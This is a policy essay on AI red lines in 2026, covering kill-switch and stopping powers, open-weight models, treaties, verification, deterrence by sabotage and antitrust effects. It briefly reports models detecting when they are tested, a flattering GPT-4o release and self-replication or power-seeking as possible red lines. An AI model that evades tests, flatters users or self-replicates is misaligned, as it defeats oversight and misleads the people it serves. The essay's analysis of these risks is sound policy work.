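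Democrats will then control Congress and want action on AI's worst harms, according to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026). The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee already published her own framework for catastrophic risks in October (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). On 19 November, three House members from both parties released an outline for a broad safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

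### What California and New York can do

The state laws in force or about to take effect are mainly about disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

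Neither law lets an official block a release because the model is too dangerous. New York requires a disclosure statement regardless of what the model can do. California came closer in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required large developers to be able to fully shut down their models. After the governor vetoed it, the state convened experts to advise on new rules. TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* notes that the experts' report kept the bill's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch.

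### The gaps in British law

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best government testing bodies, but no law lets it stop a deployment. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, points out that the institute is not a regulator. It relies on companies to cooperate, so it has no guarantee that it will see a model before release or that a company will act when the two disagree about safety.

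The committee found ten gaps in the UK's framework. Three bear directly on red lines: nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, the government lacks powers to restrict or halt a deployment, and safeguards for irreversible releases are too weak. The committee wants the government to fix all three. It also calls for statutory access to models, independent checks of safety claims, and controls on training and internal use. It believes the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society accepts.

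The first gap seems the most urgent. If ministers could stop a deployment before anyone had defined an unacceptable risk, they would be in the same position as the US Commerce Department in June, able to act but with no published limit to cite. The order matters less for access to models, because the institute could use that access straight away.

British powers would also have limited reach, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models. The UK can keep a product out of its market, but that market is small enough that a developer might accept losing it. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes an amendment, proposed by some MPs to a cybersecurity bill, that would let the government act without relying on the developer. It could close data centres and computer systems if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk. This would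 work on a foreign model running in Britain, but closing a data centre would also cut off all its other customers, and the model could keep running abroad.

The government has not committed itself. In a September letter to the committee, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### The case against stopping powers

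People who oppose these powers often worry more about the government than about the models. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, treats the June order against Anthropic as a case of arbitrary power. Londoño (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. Both write for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, but the worry extends beyond libertarians. A president who can switch off a model can threaten to do so, and a company may then change its model's answers about the president without being ordered to.

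The usual reply is that governments already have such powers and use them badly when nobody has prepared better ones. thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, blames the improvised restrictions of 2026 on the failure to pass reasonable rules earlier. Even Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, thinks that approach might be worse than an "FDA for AI", a type of licensing agency libertarians normally dislike.

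This reply is right about June, but a new law with careful safeguards does not remove the old powers. An official who finds the new procedure too slow could still send an export control letter. A stopping power will reduce abuse only if the same law bars officials from using other powers to block an AI model for the same reasons. None of the safeguards in Anthropic's framework does this.

Dividing the power would also help. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of frontier AI for security reasons, regardless of what anyone argues. He wants that control shared between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outsiders. The FRONTIER Act divides power a little by letting state attorneys general enforce its penalties, which guards against federal officials ignoring a violation by a company they like.

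#### Free expression

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that if the law did not treat a model's output as free expression, the government could dictate what a model may produce and even what it must produce. American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech before it happens, known as prior restraints. They presume these orders are unconstitutional and allow them only to prevent a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

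Peter Salib, a law professor, argues instead that a chatbot's answers are not the speech of its maker or its user, because it can produce ideas that neither ever had or endorsed. Since the answers have no protected speaker, he concludes that they are not protected speech. He accepts that the First Amendment still gives some weaker protection to tools that help people speak or listen, such as loudspeakers.

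A legislature can avoid much of this dispute by choosing its red line carefully. If an order stops a model because it breaks into other people's computers, it targets conduct that free speech law doesn't protect. An order to stop a model because it explains how to make a pathogen restricts information, so it is more open to a free speech challenge. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state's film censorship system, is a useful precedent for orders that restrict information. The court held that a censor must go to court and prove its case, that any ban before then must be brief, and that the judge must decide promptly. A provisional order that lapses unless a judge confirms it would follow the same pattern.

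#### Delay and weak evaluations

Requiring a review before release can also delay models if reviewers can't keep up. Suppose ten developers each release three major models a year and one team needs 30 days to review a model. The team can finish about 12 reviews a year, so the backlog grows by 18 a year. Three teams could finish about 36 a year and keep up. The extra staff would cost far less than the revenue developers would lose by waiting, so delay is mostly a funding problem, at least if enough qualified people want the jobs. The law can also limit reviews to models that are materially more capable or have weaker safeguards than the developer's earlier ones, the same condition under which Anthropic would require a new public report.

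Some delays cause harm that more funding can't prevent. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them, so they have to work with worse tools for every week it is under review. A regulator could give hospitals, banks and security firms early access while it finishes its tests, as happened with Mythos 5.

The weakness of current evaluations is a more serious objection, because a good procedure can't make up for a bad test. Anthropic itself writes that a mature system of independent evaluation "does not yet exist". Tests miss rare behaviour, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Opponents conclude that officials shouldn't block products on such evidence, but it can't show that a model is safe either. Where the harm would be irreversible, weak tests are therefore a reason for more caution.

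Poor tests can also give false comfort if a company treats passing them as proof that it was careful. Anthropic sensibly refuses to make compliance a defence against lawsuits, so a developer that knows about a danger the test missed would still have a reason to fix it.

### Open-weight models

All of the orders so far assume that somebody can carry them out. With an open-weight model, that means everyone who has a copy.

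Suppose 10,000 people download a model before the government orders its withdrawal. Even if hosting sites remove the files and 99% of these people delete their copies, which would be extraordinary compliance, 100 people will still have the model and be able to share it. People who refuse to delete a dangerous model are also more likely than the others to want to misuse it.

Requiring a kill switch doesn't work for these models either. A developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers, so a strict requirement would in effect ban every company it covered from releasing open-weight models. SB 1047 avoided this by defining a full shutdown to include only models under the developer's control. That kept open-weight releases legal, but the requirement didn't apply to copies other people had downloaded. Theft also puts copies beyond the developer's control, which is why Anthropic's framework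 would also require developers to protect their parameters and test their own defences.

Withdrawal orders still slow a model's spread and make misuse harder. If hosting sites and cloud companies refuse to carry a model, most casual users will give up, and running a very large model takes expensive hardware that few people own. The orders are less effective against a capable group with its own computers, and least effective against small models.

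Most of the work therefore has to happen before release. Testers should try to remove the safeguards and retrain the model for the harmful task, since somebody will do this once it is public. Developers can leave dangerous material, such as detailed virology, out of the training data. This is harder to reverse than a trained refusal but may make the model worse at legitimate science. They can also run the model on their own servers for some months before publishing the parameters, so that the regulator can see how people misuse it while the deployment can still be stopped.

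The regulator should also compare the model with what people can already download, because blocking it does little good if an equally capable one is freely available. This comparison gets harder to apply when foreign developers publish first. The Commons committee warns that Chinese companies are increasingly releasing open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control afterwards. A national ban on open releases could then leave domestic developers behind without keeping the capability from anyone.

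For dangers that arrive this way, a government has to prepare for the attack instead of the release. The second half of Anthropic's framework aims to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, wherever the capability comes from. Its measures include disease surveillance, stockpiles and better-protected infrastructure. These take years to build, so a government that waits until a dangerous model is available for download will not have them in time.

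## Agreeing on red lines between countries

If one country bans dangerous open-weight releases, developers elsewhere can still publish the same kind of model. Some red lines therefore need several governments to adopt them, while others work well enough when a single country adopts them.

### What one country can do alone

A company that can't release a model in one country may move the project to another. Even if no company moves, foreign rivals can win the customers the banned product would have served, which makes legislators reluctant to pass the ban. People can also download models released in other countries. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the Chinese government as trying to win over the rest of the world with open-source AI.

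Suppose ten developers in different countries could build a model that helps people make pathogens, and each has a 10% chance of publishing one in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a country that hosts five of them bans publication and all five obey, the chance falls to about 41%. An international agreement covering nine would cut it to 10%. The national ban is worth having, but it leaves most of the risk, and foreign developers might speed up to fill the gap.

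A country acting alone is most effective when the harm happens at home or when its own officials would cause it. The EU can restrict face recognition by European police whatever other governments do. A state that refuses to let AI launch its nuclear weapons lowers the risk of an accidental launch even if its rivals make no such promise, although its generals may worry about responding more slowly. The EU's nudification ban is harder to enforce against foreign websites, but it covers anyone who supplies the product in the EU.

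A country that hosts an AI developer can do much more to restrict the developer's models than other countries can. When the US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, users all over the world lost access. Most other governments could only have kept the model out of their own markets. A red line against superintelligence, or against publishing a model that helps with pathogens, needs nearly every country capable of developing such systems to take part, because one release anywhere may be enough to cause the harm.

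### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make the lines "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, according to the Call's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By July 2026, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed.

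None of the leading American developers signed as a company, but some of their senior staff signed as individuals. They include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who later proposed the perplexity limit, and Jason Clinton, who runs information security at Anthropic. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu.ai, signed as an organisation.

The campaign gives examples of possible red lines, such as bans on self-replication and on AI control of nuclear weapons, but it doesn't endorse any of them. Its organisers think scientists and diplomats should settle the definitions. Leaving the list open probably helped them collect signatures, because someone worried about children's safety and someone worried about autonomous weapons could sign the same statement, but it also means that 300 signatures don't show support for any particular ban. The Global Call for AI Red Lines reports that the same six areas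 of risk came up at all its workshops, and describes this as a sign of possible convergence. However, agreeing that biological weapons belong on a list is much easier than agreeing on what a model may tell a virologist.

The organisers also suggested steps for meeting the deadline. Governments could endorse some first red lines at India's AI summit in February 2026, and a UN meeting in Geneva in July could define a set of them. By the end of the year, the UN General Assembly could take up a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states could start negotiating a treaty. Even if everything had gone to plan, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left before the deadline, governments have announced no agreement of the kind the Call asked for. The campaign has had more success getting officials to discuss the subject, and diplomats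 from more than twenty countries have engaged with it.

### What governments said in late 2026

In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. China's account, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), is no more specific.

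Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September he brought executives together to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

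The day after the Shenzhen meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the presidents had agreed on a human role in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him giving two versions. In one, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" would begin without a human. Only the second would let an AI system pick targets by itself once a general had approved the operation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding comes close to a red line, but outsiders couldn't check whether it was being followed, because the evidence would be in classified records and "involved" could mean an officer who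 presses a button.

China's official account of the meeting doesn't mention the military agreement. In its only sentence on AI, Xi called on the two countries to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). That is the broadest of China's stated limits and the hardest to test. China also has a safety framework that recommends avoiding or strictly controlling certain high-risk uses, but it isn't binding, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. The clearest limit that China and the US share dates from 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

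On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The appeal contains no testable limit yet, which makes sense because common testing methods would have to come first. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and repeated his call for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

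Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call declaration on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the declaration has no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An outsider could check whether a signatory had shared an alert, but not whether it had deployed a system it shouldn't have.

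**The United Kingdom.** On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" based on four guardrails. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check their work, and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors.

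None of the four has a threshold yet, although the AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. The same announcement describes a British bill that requires organisations to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, so the government can write a testable duty. A rule on "human control" could be testable too if, for example, it required the operator to shut a model down within ten minutes during an unannounced drill.

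**Autonomous weapons.** After 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write them. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the governments did not decide whether the rules will be binding. There is no red line to test yet, but this is the only one of these initiatives in which governments have assigned people to write one.

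### What verification would need

The Global Call's organisers want any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it. They suggest a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Its job would be harder than a domestic regulator's, because the government under inspection might be helping a company hide violations.

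Computing power is probably the easiest thing to count. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, suggests tracking shipments and stocks of AI chips and adding features that report a chip's location. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Such a run would be hard to hide because it uses tens of megawatts of electricity. But the accounts have to be very accurate. If a country has a million of these chips and inspectors can account for 97% of their time, the missing 3% is equivalent to 30,000 chips running full time, enough for a secret run of that size.

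Records of chips don't show what a model can do, so inspectors would also need to examine the model or its code. The host government will fear that the inspectors are spies. Hendrycks and colleagues propose sending an AI inspector that analyses the code on site and reports only whether the facility complies. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust how the AI inspector was trained.

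Incident reports would help governments learn from each other's failures, and Guterres wants them to include near misses. But they are weak evidence of compliance, because a government that has crossed a line has the most reason not to report it. Some incidents also go unnoticed. Anthropic, for example, took at least six months to find the January break-in in its own records.

A ban is easiest to check when a breach leaves public evidence. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, and an inspector can subscribe to a chatbot and ask whether it is human. A very large training run is harder to detect, but it needs buildings and power lines that are visible in satellite images. When a developer uses a model only internally, outsiders may see no evidence of a breach. A ban on AI in nuclear command is harder still to verify, since no nuclear power will show its launch software to a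 rival.

Governments may be unable to detect breaches of even a clearly defined red line. According to the OECD.AI essay, self-replication is easier to define than "power-seeking" because it involves identifiable actions. The essay's trial definition of power-seeking covers any action that gives a system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which could include installing a useful program. But if a model copies itself inside a foreign laboratory, other governments may never find out. Negotiators could start by banning actions that other countries can see, such as publishing a model that fails an agreed test, and add other bans as inspection improves.

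### Chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing and stockpiling these weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union was a founding member but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the convention gave other countries no right to visit the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

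The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, created an organisation that inspects the stockpiles and factories its members declare. Members have destroyed every declared stockpile under its supervision, more than 72,000 tonnes, according to the Global Call's organisers. Inspection makes cheating harder and riskier, but inspectors can miss what a government doesn't declare. Syria gave up its declared stockpile and still used sarin in 2017.

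Comparing chemical and biological weapons somewhat overstates how much inspection achieves, because a chemical arsenal fills warehouses while a biological weapons programme can be hidden inside a vaccine plant. AI resembles both, since training a frontier model takes a large and visible site, but the finished model can fit on a few hard drives. Better methods also keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If governments want to base verification on data centres, they have to set it up while dangerous models still need large ones.

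### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang doubt that a treaty to pause AI development would last. They argue that militaries want the capabilities it would ban, and that states will break their promises unless somebody threatens force. They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could destroy it in return.

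A country that tries to build superintelligence before anyone else gives its rivals a reason to stop it. It could lose control of the system and endanger them, or keep control and become strong enough to dominate them. The rivals could begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, in extreme cases, missile strikes.

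The project would be hard to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. If every government expects its rivals to disable such a project, none has much reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

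The threat works only if both sides can tell which projects it covers. Suppose a country values winning the race at 3 and ordinary AI development at 1. If its rivals would disable 80% of attempts to win the race and leave ordinary projects alone, an attempt is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average, so the country prefers ordinary development. Now suppose the rivals can't tell the two apart and disable half of the ordinary projects as well. Ordinary development is then worth only 0.5 on average, so the additional attacks lead the country to prefer trying to win.

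Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this danger. They want states to agree on what each step of escalation means, open their data centres to inspection, and spare those that only run consumer services. But they don't give a measurable point at which a project becomes "destabilizing". One of their main concerns is AI that does AI research by itself, which developers are approaching gradually. Burnham warned in November that AI development might soon involve little or no human work. A government that waited for full automation could act too late, but if it acted earlier, it would be attacking something its own companies also do.

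The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weaker than it looks, because nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack. To enforce an AI red line by force, a government would have to strike first, based on intelligence about a project that might be harmless. If the target country has nuclear weapons, its leaders may not believe the threat, or may respond to a strike with a much worse one.

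Training runs often fail unpredictably, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it helps saboteurs avoid detection. But a victim that mistakes sabotage for a bug learns nothing about the consequences of continuing. A government whose training run fails because of a real bug may also blame a rival and retaliate.

Sabotage may only delay an AI project. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's centrifuges but did not end its nuclear programme. Similarly, an AI developer with copies of its code and model elsewhere can start again. Countries that fear sabotage will also want to hide and scatter their data centres, which would make them harder to inspect.

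Supporters can reply that some rules are safer than none, because governments will spy on and sabotage each other's AI projects either way. That seems right, and the new channel between Washington and Beijing could help keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. But the rules would need a definition of the forbidden project and inspectors able to recognise one, and governments that could agree on those would already have settled the hardest parts of a treaty.

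## Whether AI creates monopolies, and what bans do to competition

A red line that takes one developer's model off the market also removes a competitor. The effect on competition depends on how many others are left and whether AI already tends towards monopoly power. Monopoly power is a firm's lasting ability to set prices or terms, or to shut out rivals, without losing its market.

### How AI could produce monopoly power

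The oldest argument that AI creates monopolies is about costs. A developer spends a great deal on training a model before it earns anything, but then spends little to answer each question. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it at a lower total cost than several could. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and answering everyone's questions costs another $2 billion. One firm can serve the whole market for $3 billion, while two firms that each train a model would spend $4 billion in total, and four would spend $6 billion.

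The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has this structure, and that user data makes it worse. Users' conversations help the developer improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra also warn that economies of scale could concentrate the market.

Companies can also gain power from parts of the AI industry other than models. Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A company that controls scarce chips can influence which developers get to train large models. Cloud companies rent computing power to developers, own shares in some of them and sell competing models, so they have a reason to give their own models better terms. Amazon and the chip designer Nvidia invested in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round.

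A newer possibility is that a model speeds up its owner's research. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's discussion of a future system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Suppose a developer is six months ahead and its best model makes its research 50% faster. In a year it makes 18 months of progress at the old pace while its rivals make 12, so its lead doubles to a year. If it keeps that model for internal use, rivals can't learn from its answers either. A red line that covers only public release would not stop the developer from using the model this way.

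### The case against a natural monopoly

Goldstein and Salib (2026) reject most of this in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the Minnesota Law Review's online companion. They argue that fixed costs have to be compared with market size. By their rough figures, training GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion and running OpenAI's models about $5 billion, against expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. A market with those costs and revenues has room for several firms.

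However, that comparison counts only the cost of the training run. Goldstein and Salib note that the leading companies lose money, which they attribute mainly to spending on research and growth. But research is a fixed cost too, since developers pay for it whether they have a thousand customers or a billion. Including it would make the market look able to support fewer companies.

Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that companies behind the leader can follow it for much less money. GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train, roughly twenty times as much as the final training run of DeepSeek's much better model in late 2024. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a model to a given level halves about every eight months. They compare this to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track kept halving,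 so that a second company could soon build its own line cheaply. Small improvements at the frontier also take huge increases in computing power, so a company with a much smaller budget can get close.

But the leaders' budgets are growing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months, a figure the essay also cites. Suppose both trends hold and the leader spends $1 billion today. Its model from eight months ago cost $500 million, and a follower can now match that model for $250 million. Two years later, the leader spends $8 billion and the follower $2 billion. The follower still spends a quarter as much as the leader, but far fewer companies can afford $2 billion than $250 million.

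Goldstein and Salib are more convincing on user data. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. Good problems and realistic practice environments matter more for this than users' chats. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. They accept that user data could matter again for work such as an electrician's, where a model might have to learn by directing a person on the job.

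The essay also defends some market power, because a company that could never profit from being first would have little reason to invest. On this view, a lead of about six months is close to ideal, since it rewards innovation and then ends. But a company that always leads by six months has lasting power over customers who need the newest model, even though no single model stays ahead for long.

The evidence suggests the market can support a handful of frontier developers, though probably not dozens. It doesn't rule out a later monopoly, especially if models start to do most of the research.

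### What the market looks like now

Concentration is highest in chips. Sitaraman describes the Dutch firm ASML as the only maker of the lithography machines the industry needs. He also describes TSMC of Taiwan as by far the dominant manufacturer and Nvidia as the dominant designer. The research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking at about 70% in mid-2025. Nvidia faces more competition, including from Google, which designs its own AI chips. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sees the biggest risks in chips, power and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He worries that monopoly suppliers in these areas could squeeze AI developers.

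Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of the world cloud computing market at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. Competition authorities often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which is 10,000 for a monopoly. The three cloud firms contribute 1,410 and their many small rivals add little, so the market falls below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. The index may understate the problem for frontier developers, because few of the smaller firms can supply a data centre big enough to train a leading model.

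US officials see little problem with competition among the models themselves. Ferguson pointed to near-weekly releases as a sign that it is healthy. In March, White House economic adviser Ryan Baasch said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

Open-weight models also put competitive pressure on the leading AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that these models trailed closed models in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Their developers narrowed the gap partly by distilling American models. A White House official has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. If American companies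 stop distillation, the gap will probably widen and the leaders will have more power to charge high prices. Blocking distillation for security reasons could therefore weaken some of the best evidence against an AI monopoly.

The consumer chatbot market is much more concentrated. *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive* (Frazier, 2026) puts OpenAI's share at about 60% in January 2026, which alone contributes 3,600 to the index.

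Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because a monopolist whose costs fall may cut its prices too. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for its o3 model when it launched in 2025 and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. If the cost of supplying a million tokens fell from $8 to $0.50 over the same period, the company's margin would have risen from 20% to 60% of the price. Outsiders would need to know the company's actual costs to tell whether competition drove the price cut.

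Ease of switching matters at least as much as market share. Goldstein and Salib expect many customers to pay for more than one model, because one may be better at mathematics and another at writing code. A programmer can often send the same request to a different supplier by changing a few lines. It is harder to replace an agent that a company has connected to its accounts and given months of instructions. A large market share is therefore weaker evidence of power in casual chat than in agents that run a business.

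### How a red line can raise concentration

The cost of complying with a red line can reduce competition. Suppose proving that a model complies costs $20 million in testing. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion and 20% for one with $100 million. Frazier compares this to drug regulation, where he argues that expensive trials and slow reviews protect large pharmaceutical companies from new rivals. He also warns that regulators tend to examine new risks more strictly than familiar ones, which could lock in today's methods even if newer ones would be safer.

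The comparison fits a licence for every frontier model better than it fits a narrow ban. A company that makes accounting software spends almost nothing to comply with the EU's ban on nudification. Public laboratories could also do the expensive testing for small developers, so the government wouldn't have to exempt dangerous models just because their makers are small.

A ban can also remove a rival directly. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Suppose a regulator then blocks the only model of the firm with 30%, and its customers move to the other three in proportion to their sizes. The remaining shares are about 57%, 29% and 14%, and the index rises to about 4,290.

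The US merger guidelines presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 in a highly concentrated market. This ban raises it by almost 1,300. Customers may not spread out so evenly, though:

| What happens to the blocked firm's customers | Index afterwards |
|---|---|
| All move to the largest firm | 5,400 |
| They spread in proportion to size | About 4,290 |
| They split so as to make the market as equal as possible | 3,400 |
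| Half stay with an older model from the blocked firm and the rest spread in proportion | About 3,320 |

The index rises in every case, but the last row is probably closest to what happens when a government blocks one model rather than the whole company. The effect also depends on how long the ban lasts. Customers can wait out an 18-day shutdown like the one in June, but a year-long ban would let rivals sign long contracts.

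Blocking a firm can also lower the index if the firm is dominant enough. If one firm has 80% of a market and two others have 10% each, the index is 6,600. If the largest firm is blocked and the other two split the market equally, the index falls to 5,000.

A capability threshold may have a similar effect, because the leading developer usually reaches it first. If the leader is six months ahead and spends four months fixing its safeguards, its rivals can close most of the gap and may also copy its solution. So a line that applies to every developer can help competition at the frontier. An order against one company sends customers to its rivals without making those rivals any safer. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) quotes a Singapore-based researcher who warned that sweeping US controls could push innovation offshore.

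The third route to concentration is selective access, such as the early releases of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 to chosen partners. These releases help defenders, but if a security company gets a model three months before its competitors, it can find flaws they can't and use the results to win their customers. Large companies are more likely to have the contacts and security staff that get a company chosen.

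Just Security describes a proposal to use limited releases to slow distillation as well. Several developers might have to restrict access together, since a Chinese laboratory could learn from whichever comparable model was easiest to access. Such a restriction would shield the leading developers from cheap competitors for as long as it lasted. Governments could limit the harm by publishing the conditions for early access and admitting any company that meets them.

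Frazier accepts that more frontier developers may make loss of control or model theft more likely. He still prefers competition, calling concentration a "guarantee of stagnation". That seems too strong, since the few leading AI developers have improved their models very quickly. But regulators do face a tradeoff, because a few large companies are easier to inspect than fifty small ones but harder to do without.

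### When competition law discourages a pause

By late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But if the companies agree among themselves to release fewer or weaker products, they may be breaking competition law.

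Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, usually including agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Felstead explains that a coordinated pause could look very much like an agreement to limit output.

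The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. If each developer decides for itself to pause after a failed safety test, there is no agreement and little risk, but rivals may carry on. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor that can trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend. A formal agreement among the developers carries the most legal risk. Notifying rivals, checking compliance and punishing defectors would make a pause work, but they are also good evidence that an agreement exists.

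Safety may not be an accepted defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored AI pause, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers can't count on that.

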